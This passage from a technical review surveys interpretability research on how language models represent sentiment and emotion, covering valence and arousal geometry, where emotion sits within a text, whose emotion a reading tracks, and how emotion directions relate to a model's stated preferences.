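This difference does not include John or parties, so it is the same for "Mary loves films". Projecting onto it would separate the two attitudes perfectly. A researcher who tested only sentiment could therefore conclude that the comma held only a sentiment score, even though it held the whole clause.

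The sentiment stored at commas seems to be in a common format that depends little on which word it came from. Tigges and colleagues took directions fitted at the adjectives of a template and removed them at the commas in treebank reviews. Accuracy fell almost as much as when they removed the commas' whole vectors. A pure record of words and their roles would not explain this result, because reviewers also express sentiment through verbs and nouns. In such a record, changing "great" to "awful" would shift the vector in a direction tied to the adjective role, and a similar change to a verb would shift it in a different direction unless the two roles had similar vectors. Partly different heads read commas and phrases, which also suggests that commas hold more than a copy of the words.

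Most plausibly, punctuation holds a general record of the preceding text, and sentiment is one component of that record, already in a form that later attention heads can use. One could test this by removing the sentiment direction at the commas and asking the model about the sentiment and topic of a review. If this reading is right, the answers about sentiment should get worse while those about the topic stay the same. Replacing everything at the commas except the sentiment direction should have the opposite effect.

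## From one sentiment axis to a space of emotions

One dimension was enough for the positive-or-negative answers that Tigges and colleagues measured. Testing whether a model also separates fear from sadness requires texts that differ in emotion as well as sentiment. In 2023, *Representation Engineering*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, looked for directions for individual emotions and made steering a general method. In April 2026, three teams mapped many emotions at once. All three found valence to be the most prominent axis, but they disagree about how the emotions are arranged around it.

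### A circle or a V

The psychologist James Russell proposed in 1980 that emotions form a circle, the circumplex, with valence on one axis, arousal on the other and a neutral state at the centre. In an idealised circumplex, an emotion at angle θ has a valence of cos θ and an arousal of sin θ. If "excited" is at 45 degrees, its valence and arousal are both 0.71. "Relaxed", at −45 degrees, has the same valence but an arousal of −0.71.

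The rival layout is V-shaped. The neutral state is at the tip, where arousal is lowest, and positive and negative emotions lie along the two arms. According to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026), psychologists have increasingly adopted this layout because very pleasant and very unpleasant states tend to be more arousing than mild ones. In an idealised V, arousal equals the strength of the valence, |*v*|. A parabola, with arousal equal to *v*², is a rounded version.

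| Valence and arousal | Example | In a circle | In a V |
|---|---|---|---|
| pleasant, high arousal | excited | on the circle | on the right arm |
| unpleasant, high arousal | distressed | on the circle | on the left arm |
| pleasant, low arousal | relaxed | on the circle | empty |
| neither pleasant nor unpleasant, high arousal | surprised | on the circle | empty |
| neutral | no emotion | at the centre | at the tip |

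The correlation between |*v*| and arousal distinguishes the layouts. It is 0 for emotions spread evenly around a circle and 1 for an idealised V.

### How to build an emotion vector

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude write short stories in which a character experiences each one. With 12 stories on each of 100 topics, that makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. They then ran Claude on the stories and built the vectors in four steps:

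1. Average the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average the results over all the stories for emotion *e*, which gives *m*ₑ.
3. Subtract the average over all emotions: *v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m̄*.
4. Remove from *v*ₑ the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most.

Step 3 removes what the stories have in common. Every emotion uses the same 100 topics, so the effect of topic should mostly cancel too.

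For step 4, they ran Claude on neutral transcripts and took the top principal components *p*₁, *p*₂, … that together explain half the variance. They then subtracted the vector's projections onto them:

*v*ₑ′ = *v*ₑ − Σ (*v*ₑ·*p*ₖ)*p*ₖ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that neutral text varies mainly in formality, along *p* = (0.6, 0.8), and that the vector for "furious" is (3, 1). Its projection onto *p* is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6*p* leaves (1.44, −1.08), which is perpendicular to *p*. But if furious text is less formal than other text, this subtraction removes part of what distinguishes it. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings also hold for the vectors before this subtraction.

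To check the vectors, the researchers converted them into scores for the next word. The "desperate" vector raised the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised those of "grief" and "tears". The vectors clearly relate to the right emotions, but they come from fiction that Claude wrote, so they may reflect stereotyped portrayals.

### The main axes in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues next ran a principal component analysis on the 171 vectors, which uses no ratings of valence or arousal. The first component explains 26 per cent of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explains 15 per cent and separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. (Some of their figures show 27 and 14 per cent.) Across the 45 emotions that had human ratings from a 1977 study, the first component correlated with rated valence at 0.81 and the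 second with rated arousal at 0.66.

Squaring these correlations shows that one component accounts for 66 per cent of the variation in human valence ratings and the other for 44 per cent of the variation in arousal ratings, so the match is approximate. Fear and panic are at the unpleasant end of Claude's first component, whereas LaRowe and colleagues place sadness closest to pure displeasure.

One axis is not enough for these vectors, since about three-quarters of their variance lies outside the first component. Two axes still leave out 59 per cent. Some of that may be noise, but valence and arousal also fail to separate some familiar emotions. When researchers asked a Llama model to rate emotion words from −1 to 1, it rated anger (valence −0.67, arousal 0.87) almost the same as fear (valence −0.70, arousal 0.80). Yet when Sofroniew and colleagues sorted their vectors into ten clusters, anger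 and fear went into different ones. Dominance, the dimension from submissive to dominant, is a plausible explanation for the difference.

The 171 vectors do not represent 171 separate emotions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure in Gemma-2-27b and found a cosine similarity of 0.987 between the vectors for "afraid" and "scared". The ten clusters also changed considerably between random starts of the clustering algorithm. Groups such as joy, anger and fear kept a stable core, but their boundaries moved.

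### Valence and arousal in other models

Hollowell used a model not trained as an assistant, with new stories written by Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used the same 171 words in two smaller models, with only nine stories per emotion. Each model read its own stories and the other's.

| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
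|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27b | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The bottom four rows report each correlation at its best layer, which makes them look stronger relative to the top two. Even so, the arousal correlations are low, and they depend more on which model wrote the stories than on which model read them. van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. The valence correlations don't depend on the writing model in this way, but they do vary by layer. When Gemma-4-E4B read Apertus's stories, the correlation with valence fell to nearly zero within a few layers of its peak.

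Sofroniew and colleagues weren't surprised by the geometry in Claude, because they expected even a simple table of word vectors to show something similar. Hollowell tested this by averaging Gemma's token vectors before any layer had processed them. The first component correlated with valence at 0.48, but the second correlated with arousal at only 0.18. So much of the valence signal is available from word choice alone, while the network has to compute most of the arousal signal from context.

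Researchers have also found both dimensions by other methods. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) built emotion spaces from sparse autoencoder features and found that the dimensions of these spaces correlated with human ratings of valence and arousal.

### Recovering arousal from several components

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used real Reddit comments instead of generated stories. The comments came from GoEmotions, a dataset in which people labelled each comment as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. In Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, the researchers averaged the activations at the last token of each emotion's comments and subtracted the average for neutral comments.

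In Llama, a single principal component matched valence well (a correlation of 0.89), but the best one for arousal reached only 0.54. Sun and colleagues therefore used regression to find the weighted sum of components that best matched each set of ratings. This raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The ratings came from asking the model itself to score the 27 emotion words. With human ratings as the target instead, the correlation for arousal rose to 0.95.

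These high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the regression had only 27 emotions to fit. Ten columns of random numbers would, on average, explain 10/26 of the variation in 27 ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.62. Sun and colleagues penalised large weights in their regression, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Sun and colleagues also ran a much harder test, projecting 44,728 single words onto the fitted axes and comparing the results with human ratings. The best correlations were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The valence axis therefore generalises well, while the arousal axis accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Sun and colleagues explain the weak arousal result by saying that arousal depends on context, which single words lack. This is part of the explanation, but the people who rated the words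 had no context either.

Hollowell attributes the weak arousal component to the short list of emotions. When he repeated his own analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between the second component and arousal dropped from 0.67 to 0.43. The number of emotions can't be the whole explanation, because van der Ben and colleagues used all 171 and still got low figures.

The choice of emotions probably matters as well. In Llama's ratings, only two of the 27 GoEmotions labels, sadness and disappointment, have arousal below zero. The standard deviation of the ratings is 0.71 for valence and 0.38 for arousal. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, so arousal will tend to rank low when most emotions on the list have fairly high arousal.

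### A V-shaped map from pairwise distances

Choi and Weber also used GoEmotions, but they started from distances between emotions instead of vectors. They studied Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, then repeated the work on LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. For each comment, they prompted the model to pick one emotion from a list and averaged its activations over the whole prompt. They then trained a linear classifier for every pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance. If a classifier separates joy from anger with 98 per cent accuracy, but anger from annoyance with only 80 per cent, then joy is further from anger than annoyance is. Finally, they used multidimensional scaling to turn the table of distances into a map.

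The resulting maps look roughly like a V, with positive emotions along one arm, negative ones along the other, and neutral near the point where the arms meet. Choi and Weber judged this shape by eye. They also rotated and rescaled each map to fit human ratings of valence and arousal for 17 of the categories. The fit was better than chance in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma, 17 of 32 in Mistral and 34 of 80 in LLaMA.

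Gemma chose the right emotion for only 19.4 per cent of comments, Mistral for 13.7 and LLaMA for 21.3, compared with less than 4 per cent for random guessing. Choi and Weber built the maps only from comments that the model had classified correctly, which presumably express their emotion most plainly. They found that misclassified comments lay closer to the boundary between two emotions, so including them would have reduced the distances. Because of this selection, the label also always matches the model's answer, so the classifiers may partly detect which answer the model is about to give.

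Choi and Weber conclude that the variance is spread over many dimensions. They measure this with the participation ratio, (Σ*λ*)²/Σ*λ*², where each *λ* is the variance along one dimension of the map. The ratio equals *n* if the variance is split equally among *n* dimensions. It was about 17 in Gemma and between 9 and 14 in Mistral.

Those numbers may reflect the distance measure more than the models. The maps had 20 emotion categories for Gemma and 16 for Mistral, so the highest possible ratios were about 19 and 15. In Gemma the average classifier was over 90 per cent accurate, which makes almost all the distances nearly equal. Twenty points at equal distances from one another need 19 dimensions, just as three need two (a triangle) and four need three (a pyramid). An almost perfect classifier for every pair would therefore give a high participation ratio even if a few pairs of emotions were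 actually much further apart than others.

### How method could produce either shape

Both teams used the GoEmotions dataset, but Sun and colleagues report a circle, while Choi and Weber report a V. Both shapes are less certain than they appear.

Sun and colleagues measured how circular their map is by fitting a circle to the emotions. They then divided the emotions' mean distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect circle would score infinity. The best scores were 4.08 in Llama, 3.13 in Qwen3-8B and 2.76 in Qwen3-14B. Points scattered evenly over a disc, with no ring, would score about 2.83, so only Llama is clearly above that. A high score also doesn't rule out a V with a rounded tip. Five points on the parabola *a* = *v*², at *v* = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, score over 20, because an arc of a circle fits them well.

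The position of the neutral state would help to decide this, but their circle contains only the 27 emotions. The analysis also centres the vectors and ratings on the average emotion, which has an arousal of 0.51 by Llama's ratings, so an emotion in the lower half of such a map need not be calm. Gratitude, for example, is below average in this list with a rating of 0.42.

The V has a different weakness, because Choi and Weber kept only emotion categories with at least 100 correctly classified comments. By Llama's ratings, the five least aroused labels are sadness, disappointment, relief, remorse and grief. The filter removed relief, remorse and grief from both Gemma's and Mistral's maps, and also removed disappointment from Mistral's. In a circle, these labels would have filled the lower left and lower right, which are empty in a V.

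Using accuracy as a distance can also bend a straight line into a V. Suppose that negative, neutral and positive comments differ only in valence and lie on one line, with neutral in the middle. If a classifier separates neutral from either end with 95 per cent accuracy, the two ends should be 1.9 apart. But accuracy can't exceed 1, so even if the classifier separates the ends perfectly, the map is a triangle with sides of 0.95, 0.95 and 1. Neutral then sits about 0.81 from the line joining the other two, which makes a V even though the comments don't differ in arousal. Choi and Weber repeated their analysis with cosine distances, which don't have this ceiling, and the maps still matched human ratings, so the ceiling is unlikely to explain everything.

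The ratings fit neither idealised shape. Across Llama's 27 ratings, the strength of valence, |*v*|, and arousal correlate at about −0.09. Surprise and realization have weak valence and high arousal, where a V should be empty, while sadness has strong valence and low arousal. For 171 emotions in Gemma-2-27b, Hollowell found a correlation of 0.24 between the strength of valence and the second component, which he calls a partial version of the parabola. His list includes calm states such as "serene" and "nostalgic", so it is a fair test for the lower half of a circle.

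Sun and colleagues' own steering experiment also provides some evidence for the V. They added their valence axis to Llama's activations and had another model score the output on scales from 1 to 5. Steering towards pleasant text raised arousal by 0.49, and steering towards unpleasant text raised it by 0.22. But steering along the arousal axis barely changed valence. Llama can evidently vary arousal separately, as a circle requires, even though strong valence and high arousal tend to go together in what it writes.

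### Curved, but nearly flat

A model can represent emotion linearly even if emotions form a V in a plane, because one can still read valence and arousal by projecting onto two straight axes. The V only describes which combinations of valence and arousal occur.

Choi and Weber measured the curvature with Isomap, a method that estimates distances along a path through neighbouring points. For example, on a V with anger at (−1, 1), neutral at (0, 0) and joy at (1, 1), the straight distance from anger to joy is 2, but the path through neutral is 2.83, or 1.41 times as long. The ratio of path distance to straight distance was between 1.00 and 1.80 for most pairs in Gemma, and between 0.80 and 1.42 for most pairs in Mistral. A path can't be shorter than a straight line between the same points, so the ratios below 1 must come from noise or from how the distances were estimated.

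The curvature had little practical effect, and Choi and Weber call the emotion spaces "almost Euclidean". When they allowed only one dimension, Isomap preserved each emotion's neighbours better than the linear method, improving a score with a maximum of 1 by 0.16 in Gemma and 0.13 in Mistral. With two or more dimensions, the methods differed by less than 0.03. A V fits in a flat plane, but fitting it on a line requires either folding its arms onto each other or unrolling them.

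The V suggests a problem for steering, however, because a straight line from joy to anger passes through states of high arousal and neutral valence, which a V leaves empty. Activations there might be unlike any the model normally produces. Choi and Weber tested this in LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct with the prompt "Write one sentence." They steered either directly from one emotion to the other or by combining two directions, one from the first emotion to neutral and one from neutral to the target. Three people rated 20 sentences per condition on a scale from 1 to 10.

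| Steering | Valence | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Towards joy, directly | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Towards joy, through neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 |
| Towards anger, directly | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Towards anger, through neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 |

Steering towards either target shifted the tone as intended, but steering towards anger also made the text incoherent, and about 40 per cent of its recognisable words were expletives. Going through neutral didn't make the angry sentences more coherent, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that the straight path caused the problem. Choi and Weber suggest that training the model to be a polite assistant may have made negative states harder to reach.

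A simpler possibility is that the model's ordinary sentences are already closer to joy than to anger, so steering of the same strength moves them further from normal in one direction than in the other. Ratings of unsteered sentences would have shown where the model starts, but the raters saw none. It would also have helped to test different strengths for the two emotions, since all four conditions used the same strength.

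### The sentiment direction and the valence axis in one model

If valence is the main axis among emotions, it could be the same direction as sentiment. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* compares the two in its two Qwen2.5 models. It builds vectors for eight emotions from GoEmotions, then computes a valence axis by subtracting the average of anger, sadness, fear and disgust from the average of joy, love, excitement and gratitude. For sentiment, it takes the mean difference between positive and negative film reviews from the treebank, and does the same for tweets. Cleaning removes the dominant component of neutral text, which, as described earlier, had masked the similarity between the two directions.

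| Model and source of sentiment direction | Cosine before cleaning | Cosine after cleaning | Steering effect of valence axis | Steering effect of sentiment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, film reviews | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| 3B, film reviews | 0.23 | 0.55 | 1.21 | 2.33 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 3B, tweets | 0.17 | 0.66 | 1.21 | 1.31 |

The steering columns show how far adding each cleaned valence axis or sentiment direction moved the model's preference for "positive" over "negative" as an answer. The added vector was 5 per cent as long as the activation. The valence axis had almost as much effect as the sentiment direction on tweets, but only about half to two-thirds as much on film reviews.

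After cleaning, the sentiment and valence directions are clearly related, since random directions in these models would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or 0.03. But they are not identical, as a cosine of 0.72 still means an angle of 44 degrees. Some of that angle may come from differences between the texts rather than between sentiment and valence. GoEmotions comments are more like tweets than film reviews, which fits the higher cosines for tweets. If the sentiment directions from reviews and from tweets also had a cosine of about 0.7 with each other, there would be little reason to treat valence as separate from sentiment.

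The other differences among the eight emotions also contribute to sentiment. In the smaller model, the cleaned valence axis accounts for 51 per cent of the squared length of the sentiment direction from tweets, while the space spanned by all eight emotion vectors accounts for 67 per cent. For film reviews, the figures are 36 and 50 per cent. Half of the squared length of the film-review direction therefore lies outside the emotion space, perhaps because a reviewer can call a plot predictable without expressing any of the eight emotions.

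A valence axis can nevertheless be about as good as a sentiment direction at ranking reviews. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one using much the same method as Radwan's *Nine Emotion Centroids*, but from 50 paraphrases of one short story per category. In Qwen3-4B, this axis ranked pairs of positive and negative treebank sentences correctly 83.2 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent for a classifier trained on 5,000 sentiment labels. The method worked well in six sizes of Qwen3 and in Mistral-7B, but it found no clear valence axis in a small Pythia model, although Tigges and colleagues had found a sentiment direction in that family. A model can apparently have a usable sentiment direction even if valence is not the largest difference among its representations of emotional stories.

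## Where in a text emotion is represented, and whose emotion it is

The emotion vectors in the last section came from averages over whole stories, so they don't show which tokens carry the emotion. In the sentiment circuits, attention heads copied sentiment from emotional words to commas and names, and later heads read it there. To see whether models handle emotion the same way, researchers have to measure it token by token. Sofroniew and colleagues did this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, often with pairs of prompts that differ in one word.

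### The colon before a reply

A chat reaches the model as one text where each turn begins with a label and a colon. The colon after "Assistant" is the last token before the reply. It has no emotional meaning, so it is a natural place to look for something like the sentiment stored at commas.

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages that call for a reply with a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. Every message ends with "What do you think?" The researchers projected Claude's activations onto the emotion vectors at the full stop before that question, at the colon before the reply, and over the first 20 tokens of the reply.

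These readings correlated with the reply's at 0.87 for the colon and 0.59 for the full stop. The colon therefore accounts for 76 per cent of the variation in the reply (the square of its correlation), and the full stop for 35 per cent. The colon and the full stop correlated with each other at only 0.11. This is barely compatible with the other two correlations, since the minimum would be about 0.115 if all three came from the same data, so it may come from a different selection of emotions.

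Activation of the "loving" vector rose between the full stop and the colon for all eight messages. If the correlations pool emotions as well as messages, a warm tone shared by all Claude's replies could produce part of the 0.87 correlation, even if activations at the colon barely distinguished one message from another.

The colon also differs from a comma in the middle of a text. Claude produces the first word of the reply from the colon, so the activations there must contain whatever that word depends on, as with the question mark in the logic experiments. The result is therefore better evidence that Claude prepares the tone of a reply in advance than that it stores emotion for later use. In addition, the colon experiment only compared readings, while the comma experiments changed activations and observed different answers.

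### Predicting how a sentence will end

Gagne and Dayan (2023) found an early sign of such forward-looking information in GPT-2. In *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, they ran the model on 2 million sentences from Reddit, then trained smaller models to predict from its hidden state at each token how positive or negative the whole sentence would be. Another language model scored the complete sentences.

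Given the beginning of any sentence, the predictor outputs a range of possible final scores. In "I think this is such", the range is widest at "such", when a judgement is clearly coming but could be positive or negative. The range then narrows as the sentence continues.

On a million new sentences, the share of final scores below each predicted quantile was within one percentage point of the correct share for valence, and within 2 to 7 points for determination, admiration, annoyance and anxiety. A predictor that ignored the sentence and always gave the overall distribution would do just as well on this test. The predictions also matched the actual endings of sentences with common openings, such as "Thank you" and "This is the", which is stronger evidence. At the word "but", predicted valence often switched between positive and negative, and after "Some days are really hard, but" predicted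 determination rose.

Gagne and Dayan trained their predictors on the outcome, so the predictors may have combined clues about topic and grammar that GPT-2 itself never combines into an expected sentiment. The colon result doesn't have this weakness, because Sofroniew and colleagues built their vectors from stories instead of fitting them to Claude's replies.

### Context and negation

In another of Sofroniew and colleagues' prompts, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In early layers, the reading on the "happy" vector differs between the two versions mainly at the changed word. In late layers, the difference continues into the shared words. It peaks at "throwing", is small through the rest of the party description, and becomes large again at the colon.

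*World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that averages of static word vectors, which ignore context, can identify the emotion of a story, even on new topics and when the writer is not allowed to name the emotion. Much of the evidence that a model represents emotion concepts could therefore come from vocabulary. Comparing identical words in different contexts controls for this. The static vector for "throwing" is the same in both versions of the marriage prompt, so the difference in Claude's late layers must come from the earlier words.

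The same holds for a prompt in which only the dose changes. The user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for more. The digits "1" and "8" produce no clear difference in early layers, but in late layers the "terrified" vector is more active for the dangerous dose, especially at the colon.

To test negation, Sofroniew and colleagues compared statements in which users say they are feeling an emotion with statements in which they say they are not. At the emotion word, the readings for the two versions are similar in early layers, but the reading for the negated version drops to nearly zero by the late layers.

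In GPT-2 small, negation usually reversed the sign of the sentiment activation instead of removing it. The difference makes sense, because positive and negative sentiment are opposites, whereas someone who isn't afraid doesn't necessarily feel any other particular emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues compare their results on context and negation with the sentiment work, but they don't extend the comparison to the colon or to people a text mentions again.

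Hollowell found more evidence of emotion at neutral tokens in Gemma-2-27b. On ordinary text, at least 52 per cent of the 171 emotion vectors peaked at a token that expresses no concept. Even when a document contained the emotion word itself, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. This would be expected if the model summarizes emotion at neutral tokens, but Hollowell treats it as a warning against judging a vector's meaning from its peaks. A peak also doesn't show that the model uses information from that position when it processes later tokens.

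### People mentioned again

In the party stories, Pythia-2.8b had to connect each attitude with the right person. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 texts with a similar structure, in which two people feel different emotions and a later statement mentions both people again. When "her" refers back to a calm friend, for example, the activation of the "calm" vector is low in early layers and rises in later ones, while the activation for the other person's emotion stays low.

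This is similar to the repeated "John" in the party stories. A pronoun has no emotion of its own, so the model has to identify whom it refers to and then retrieve that person's emotion, which would explain why the reading rises only in later layers. Path patching in Pythia traced the sentiment from the comma to the repeated name and on to the answer, whereas the readings in Claude show only that the emotion reaches "her", not which token it came from or which heads moved it.

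### The search for a constantly active emotion

People who receive terrible news usually stay sad while they talk about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similarly persistent signal in Claude, a direction that would represent a speaker's emotion at every token, whatever the speaker was saying. They generated dialogues with an introduction that describes how the speaker feels, then trained a logistic regression to identify that emotion from the activations on the speaker's turns. Random guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 6.7 per cent of the time.

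| What the speaker does | Accuracy on new dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The probe failed on ordinary documents. The passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotion, and the readings were very low overall. The researchers concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of its training data.

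The low score on neutral topics supports this. In at least three of the other conditions, a model wrote the introduction and the speaker's words together, so the stated emotion could have influenced the speaker's wording. For neutral topics, the researchers added a new introduction to a dialogue that was already neutral, so the speaker's wording was much less likely to carry traces of the stated emotion.

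Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if Claude does keep track of a character's lasting emotion, it does so either nonlinearly or in the keys and values of earlier tokens. The second possibility would work like this if a text started with "John is furious." and moved on to a bus timetable, and the value at the full stop carried an anger of 1. At "timetable", an attention head might give the full stop a weight of 0.02 and so write an anger of 0.02. When the text returned to "John", the head's query would match the full stop's key, the weight would rise to 0.9, and the head would write an anger of 0.9. A probe at "timetable" would find almost no anger, even though the model could have retrieved it at any point.

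A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, whereas the recurrent network of 2017 could not, so its sentiment unit had to keep its value through neutral passages. The marriage prompt fits this account, since the difference is small during the party description and large at the colon. But nobody has tested the account directly in Claude. One could do so by exchanging the values at the earlier tokens while freezing the attention patterns, as in the party stories, and checking whether the later readings change.

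Some indirect evidence comes from a smaller model. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) measured attention in Llama-3.2-3B as it replied to 200 emotional messages. Tokens related to the user's emotion received 1.89 times as much attention as other tokens in the message, mostly in layers 10 to 15, which overlap with the layers where a probe could best identify the emotion. As the researchers point out, attention to a token doesn't show that it influenced the reply, and the whole user message received only 5.8 per cent of the total attention.

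### Layers, heads and neurons

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, intervened on language models to find out where they infer an emotion. They used short descriptions of events whose writers had reported how they felt, such as "A housemate came at me with a knife" (fear). Ten models chose from 13 emotion labels. Their choices matched the writers' reports only about 40 per cent of the time or somewhat more, compared with about 50 per cent for human readers, and the researchers analysed only the matching cases.

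Tak and colleagues copied activations at the last token of the prompt from one description to another. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, copying the attention output transferred the emotion mainly in layers 9 to 11. Copying the MLP output worked in slightly later layers. Around layer 9, the last token starts to attend to the emotional words. They propose that attention heads gather the emotion from the text and the MLPs then process it.

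| Model | Task or measurement | Layers | Total layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | sentiment of a review | 6–11 | 12 |
| Pythia-2.8b | attitudes of two people | 12–22 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | emotion of a writer | 9–11 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | attention to emotional tokens | 10–15 | 28 |

The layers are roughly similar, but Tak and colleagues found no sign of a summary position. They tested the last token of the event description, and it was not especially important. This doesn't rule out such storage in longer texts, because their question comes right after a short description, and in the party stories full stops mattered least, relative to the words, when no other text came in between. Tak and colleagues also changed one token position at a time, which can miss information that several tokens share.

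Researchers have linked emotions to appraisals, which are a person's judgements about an event, such as how pleasant it was and who caused it. They fitted a direction to each appraisal and removed the part it shared with the others. Adding the direction for "someone else caused this" at layer 9 made the model answer "anger" more often, and subtracting it made the model answer "guilt" more often. Both emotions are negative, so a sentiment axis alone could not explain this change.

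*Do LLMs "Feel"?* studied how a model expresses an emotion rather than how it recognises one. It prompted Llama-3.2-3B with 480 everyday events and instructions to reply with a particular emotion, such as anger, then built vectors for six emotions from the activations at the last token. It ranked neurons by how much their output adds along each vector, and attention heads by how much removing them reduced the activation along that vector.

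Removing the top two to four neurons per layer caused most of the drop in the emotion reading, and removing up to 128 added little. The method partly guarantees this result, because the study chose neurons that write along the same vectors it used to measure the drop. The generated text is better evidence. Activating the selected neurons and heads, with no instruction about emotion, produced the intended tone in 99.65 per cent of replies, compared with 91.22 per cent for steering with the vectors.

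The circuits for different emotions had an average overlap of 0.056 for neurons and 0.454 for heads. The study concludes that emotions have separate neurons but share attention pathways. But each layer in this model has only 24 heads and 8,192 neurons, and the circuits contain an average of ten components per attention or MLP block. Two random sets of ten heads would share about 42 per cent of their members, or 26 per cent of the heads that appear in either set, while two random sets of ten neurons would share about 0.1 per cent. If the components are spread evenly, the overlap between heads is not far above chance, and the overlap between neurons is many times chance.

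The sentiment circuits also show which tokens each head reads from and writes to. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* intervened only at the last token, so its circuits can't show whether information about emotion passes through commas or names before reaching that token.

### Whose emotion a reading represents

A high reading on an emotion vector does not by itself show whose emotion the model is representing. The emotion could be the writer's, a character's or the next speaker's, or the reading could reflect how people would normally react to the situation. In the Tylenol prompt, the "terrified" vector is high during a message from a user who feels great. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as Claude's assessment of the danger.

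To separate speakers, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI and assigned each party an emotion at random. From each party's turns, they built one set of vectors for the present speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. The present-speaker vectors from the human's turns closely resembled those from the AI's turns. The other-party vectors also resembled each other, but they were nearly perpendicular to the present-speaker vectors. The pattern was the same when generic names replaced the human and the AI. Claude therefore seems to distinguish the present speaker's emotions from the other party's, with no special set of vectors for its own. The vectors built from stories are closer to the present-speaker set.

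The other-speaker vectors also seem to include a reaction to the emotion. The vector for an angry partner is most similar to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry" (a cosine of 0.36), "guilty" and "docile". When the researchers steered Claude's answer to a plain greeting with the vector for a frightened partner, Claude offered reassurance, whereas with the present-speaker vector for fear it pleaded for help. Some of the steered replies were barely coherent. Claude had also written the dialogues, so the vectors may reflect the responses it treats as suitable.

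Bollepally and colleagues also found that replies do not simply copy the user's emotion. The average cosine with the vector for the user's emotion fell from 0.239 in the messages to 0.125 in the replies. It fell most for anger and fury but rose for gratitude, as one would expect if the assistant returns thanks and tries to calm anger.

Hidden emotions are even harder to attribute. Sofroniew and colleagues built vectors from dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and displays another. They call these "emotion deflection" vectors because the vectors seem to represent not expressing an emotion. They had little in common with the ordinary vectors for the hidden emotions. The anger-deflection vector responds to phrases such as "I am not angry" where anger would be natural, and steering with the sadness-deflection vector made a grieving character say "I'm fine". When users insulted Claude,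 the anger-deflection vector was active during its calm replies and the ordinary anger vector was not. But some deflection vectors also responded to strongly positive messages, which the researchers could not explain.

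## What emotion directions change in a model's choices

Steering or patching along the sentiment direction changed the label a model gave to a review or the tone of the text it wrote, both of which are themselves positive or negative. Three studies from 2026 tested whether emotion directions affect different kinds of output, namely which of two tasks a model chooses and whether it refuses a request.

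### Preferences between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, such as explaining science in simple terms, formatting tables and helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which activity it would prefer in every pair, in both orders (4,032 questions), and compared its scores for "A" and "B" as the next token. They used the results to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting tables 1,374 and the fraud 583.

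They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity, took the activations at the words naming the activity, and projected them onto the emotion vectors. The projection onto the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and the projection onto "hostile" at −0.74. A correlation of 0.71 accounts for only half the variation in scores, so there were many exceptions. Openly admitting uncertainty had the highest score (2,885) but a "blissful" projection close to zero. Boring work had one of the higher "blissful" projections but a score of only 1,159.

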